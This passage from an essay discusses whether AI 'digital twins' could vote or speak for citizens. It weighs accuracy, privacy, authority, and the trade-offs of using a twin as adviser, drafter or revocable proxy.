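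Perfect twins would partly answer another of Lazar and Manuali's worries, about collective intelligence. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if a question has a correct answer and each voter independently has a better than even chance of finding it, the majority of a large group will almost always vote for it. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If their agents all repeat the judgment of one model that is right 60% of the time, the majority is right no more often than the model. Perfect twins would be as varied as their owners, so the majority would again be right about 98% of the time. But they could not supply what Lazar and Manuali expect from argument between people, such as facts that come out only when someone is challenged, or a proposal nobody has thought of yet.

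The objections about taking part and meeting opponents would still hold, because they concern what Anna herself does. The losing side would have less to complain about, since the result would be the same as in a referendum with full turnout. But they would need some proof that other people's agents were perfect, and it is hard to check an agent against its owner's wishes while keeping those wishes secret.

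Greater accuracy makes some dangers worse. A stolen twin could reveal how Anna would vote on anything and which arguments would sway her, whereas a stolen ballot paper reveals only one choice. Gudiño-Rosero warns that a government turning authoritarian could use such a system to monitor and control people. Lavi replies that banks and armies also depend on digital security, and that people now care less about political privacy. The second point is weak because, although many people post their opinions online, secret ballots also protect those who don't and make it harder to buy or threaten voters. Deskilling could also get worse, since people have less reason to check an agent that is always right.

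Accuracy also can't give a twin authority. Even if pollsters could predict every ballot, there would still be good reason to hold the election, because citizens vote to confer power as well as to reveal their preferences. A patient preference predictor is easier to justify in this respect, because doctors can't ask an unconscious patient. Anna can speak for herself, and she can also give her twin permission in advance. What that permission should cover depends on the twin's task.

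### Adviser, drafter or proxy

Anna could give her twin a more limited role than that of an independent representative.

| Role | What the twin does | What it most needs to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Picks out bills she may care about and suggests how to vote | Her priorities, and how likely it is to be wrong |
| Drafter | Writes a letter or speech for her to edit | Her reasons and doubts |
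| Revocable proxy | Votes unless she steps in | All of the above, and how she would respond to new facts, arguments and pressure |

Mistakes do the least harm when the twin only advises Anna, because she still casts the vote and can still talk to the paramedic. Gudiño-Rosero favours using twins mainly for this kind of decision support. The risk is that she will accept a wrong account of her own opinion, as many people did in the choice-blindness experiments. Having her state her view before she sees a suggestion could reduce this risk, as could quoting the remarks on which the suggestion is based. If she only wants a summary of the arguments on both sides, the adviser doesn't need a model of her.

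Predicting Anna's vote is of little use when drafting for her. The smaller stand-in's remark that a statement captured the nuances well might match a participant's verdict, but it would add nothing to a discussion. A useful draft has to contain Anna's own reasons, so she should write down her main one before reading it. She also takes responsibility for the final version by signing it, which the participants whom Jarrett and colleagues simulated could never do.

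A proxy needs the greatest fidelity because it acts without the person it represents. Supporters rely on her power to overrule it, but she can do that only if she hears about a vote while it can still be changed. The Stanford students could only watch their agents. *Training AI to Govern for Us* compares running an agent without being able to follow its reasoning to handing your proxy to a stranger.

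A veto also takes time. In the earlier example, Anna's imperfect twin was at least 80% confident on 110 of 200 questions and wrong on 16 of those. If it did equally well on the roughly 6,000 bills Hidalgo counted in a two-year US House session, it would vote on 3,300 without asking her and get 480 of those wrong. It would refer the other 2,700 to her, or almost four a day. The referrals would take up much of the time she had hoped to save, and she would not see the 480 mistakes unless she checked the confident votes too. A delay before votes became final would let her do so, but few people would check thousands of them.

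How accurate a proxy must be also depends on what it votes on. Lazar and Manuali think democratic values matter much more when a decision involves the state's power to coerce people. Shareholder votes, like those in the Stanford test, are therefore a better place to start, and shareholders already appoint proxies. If Anna's twin misjudges a vote on executive pay, she can sell her shares, but a bill it helps pass binds her and everyone else until a later parliament repeals it.
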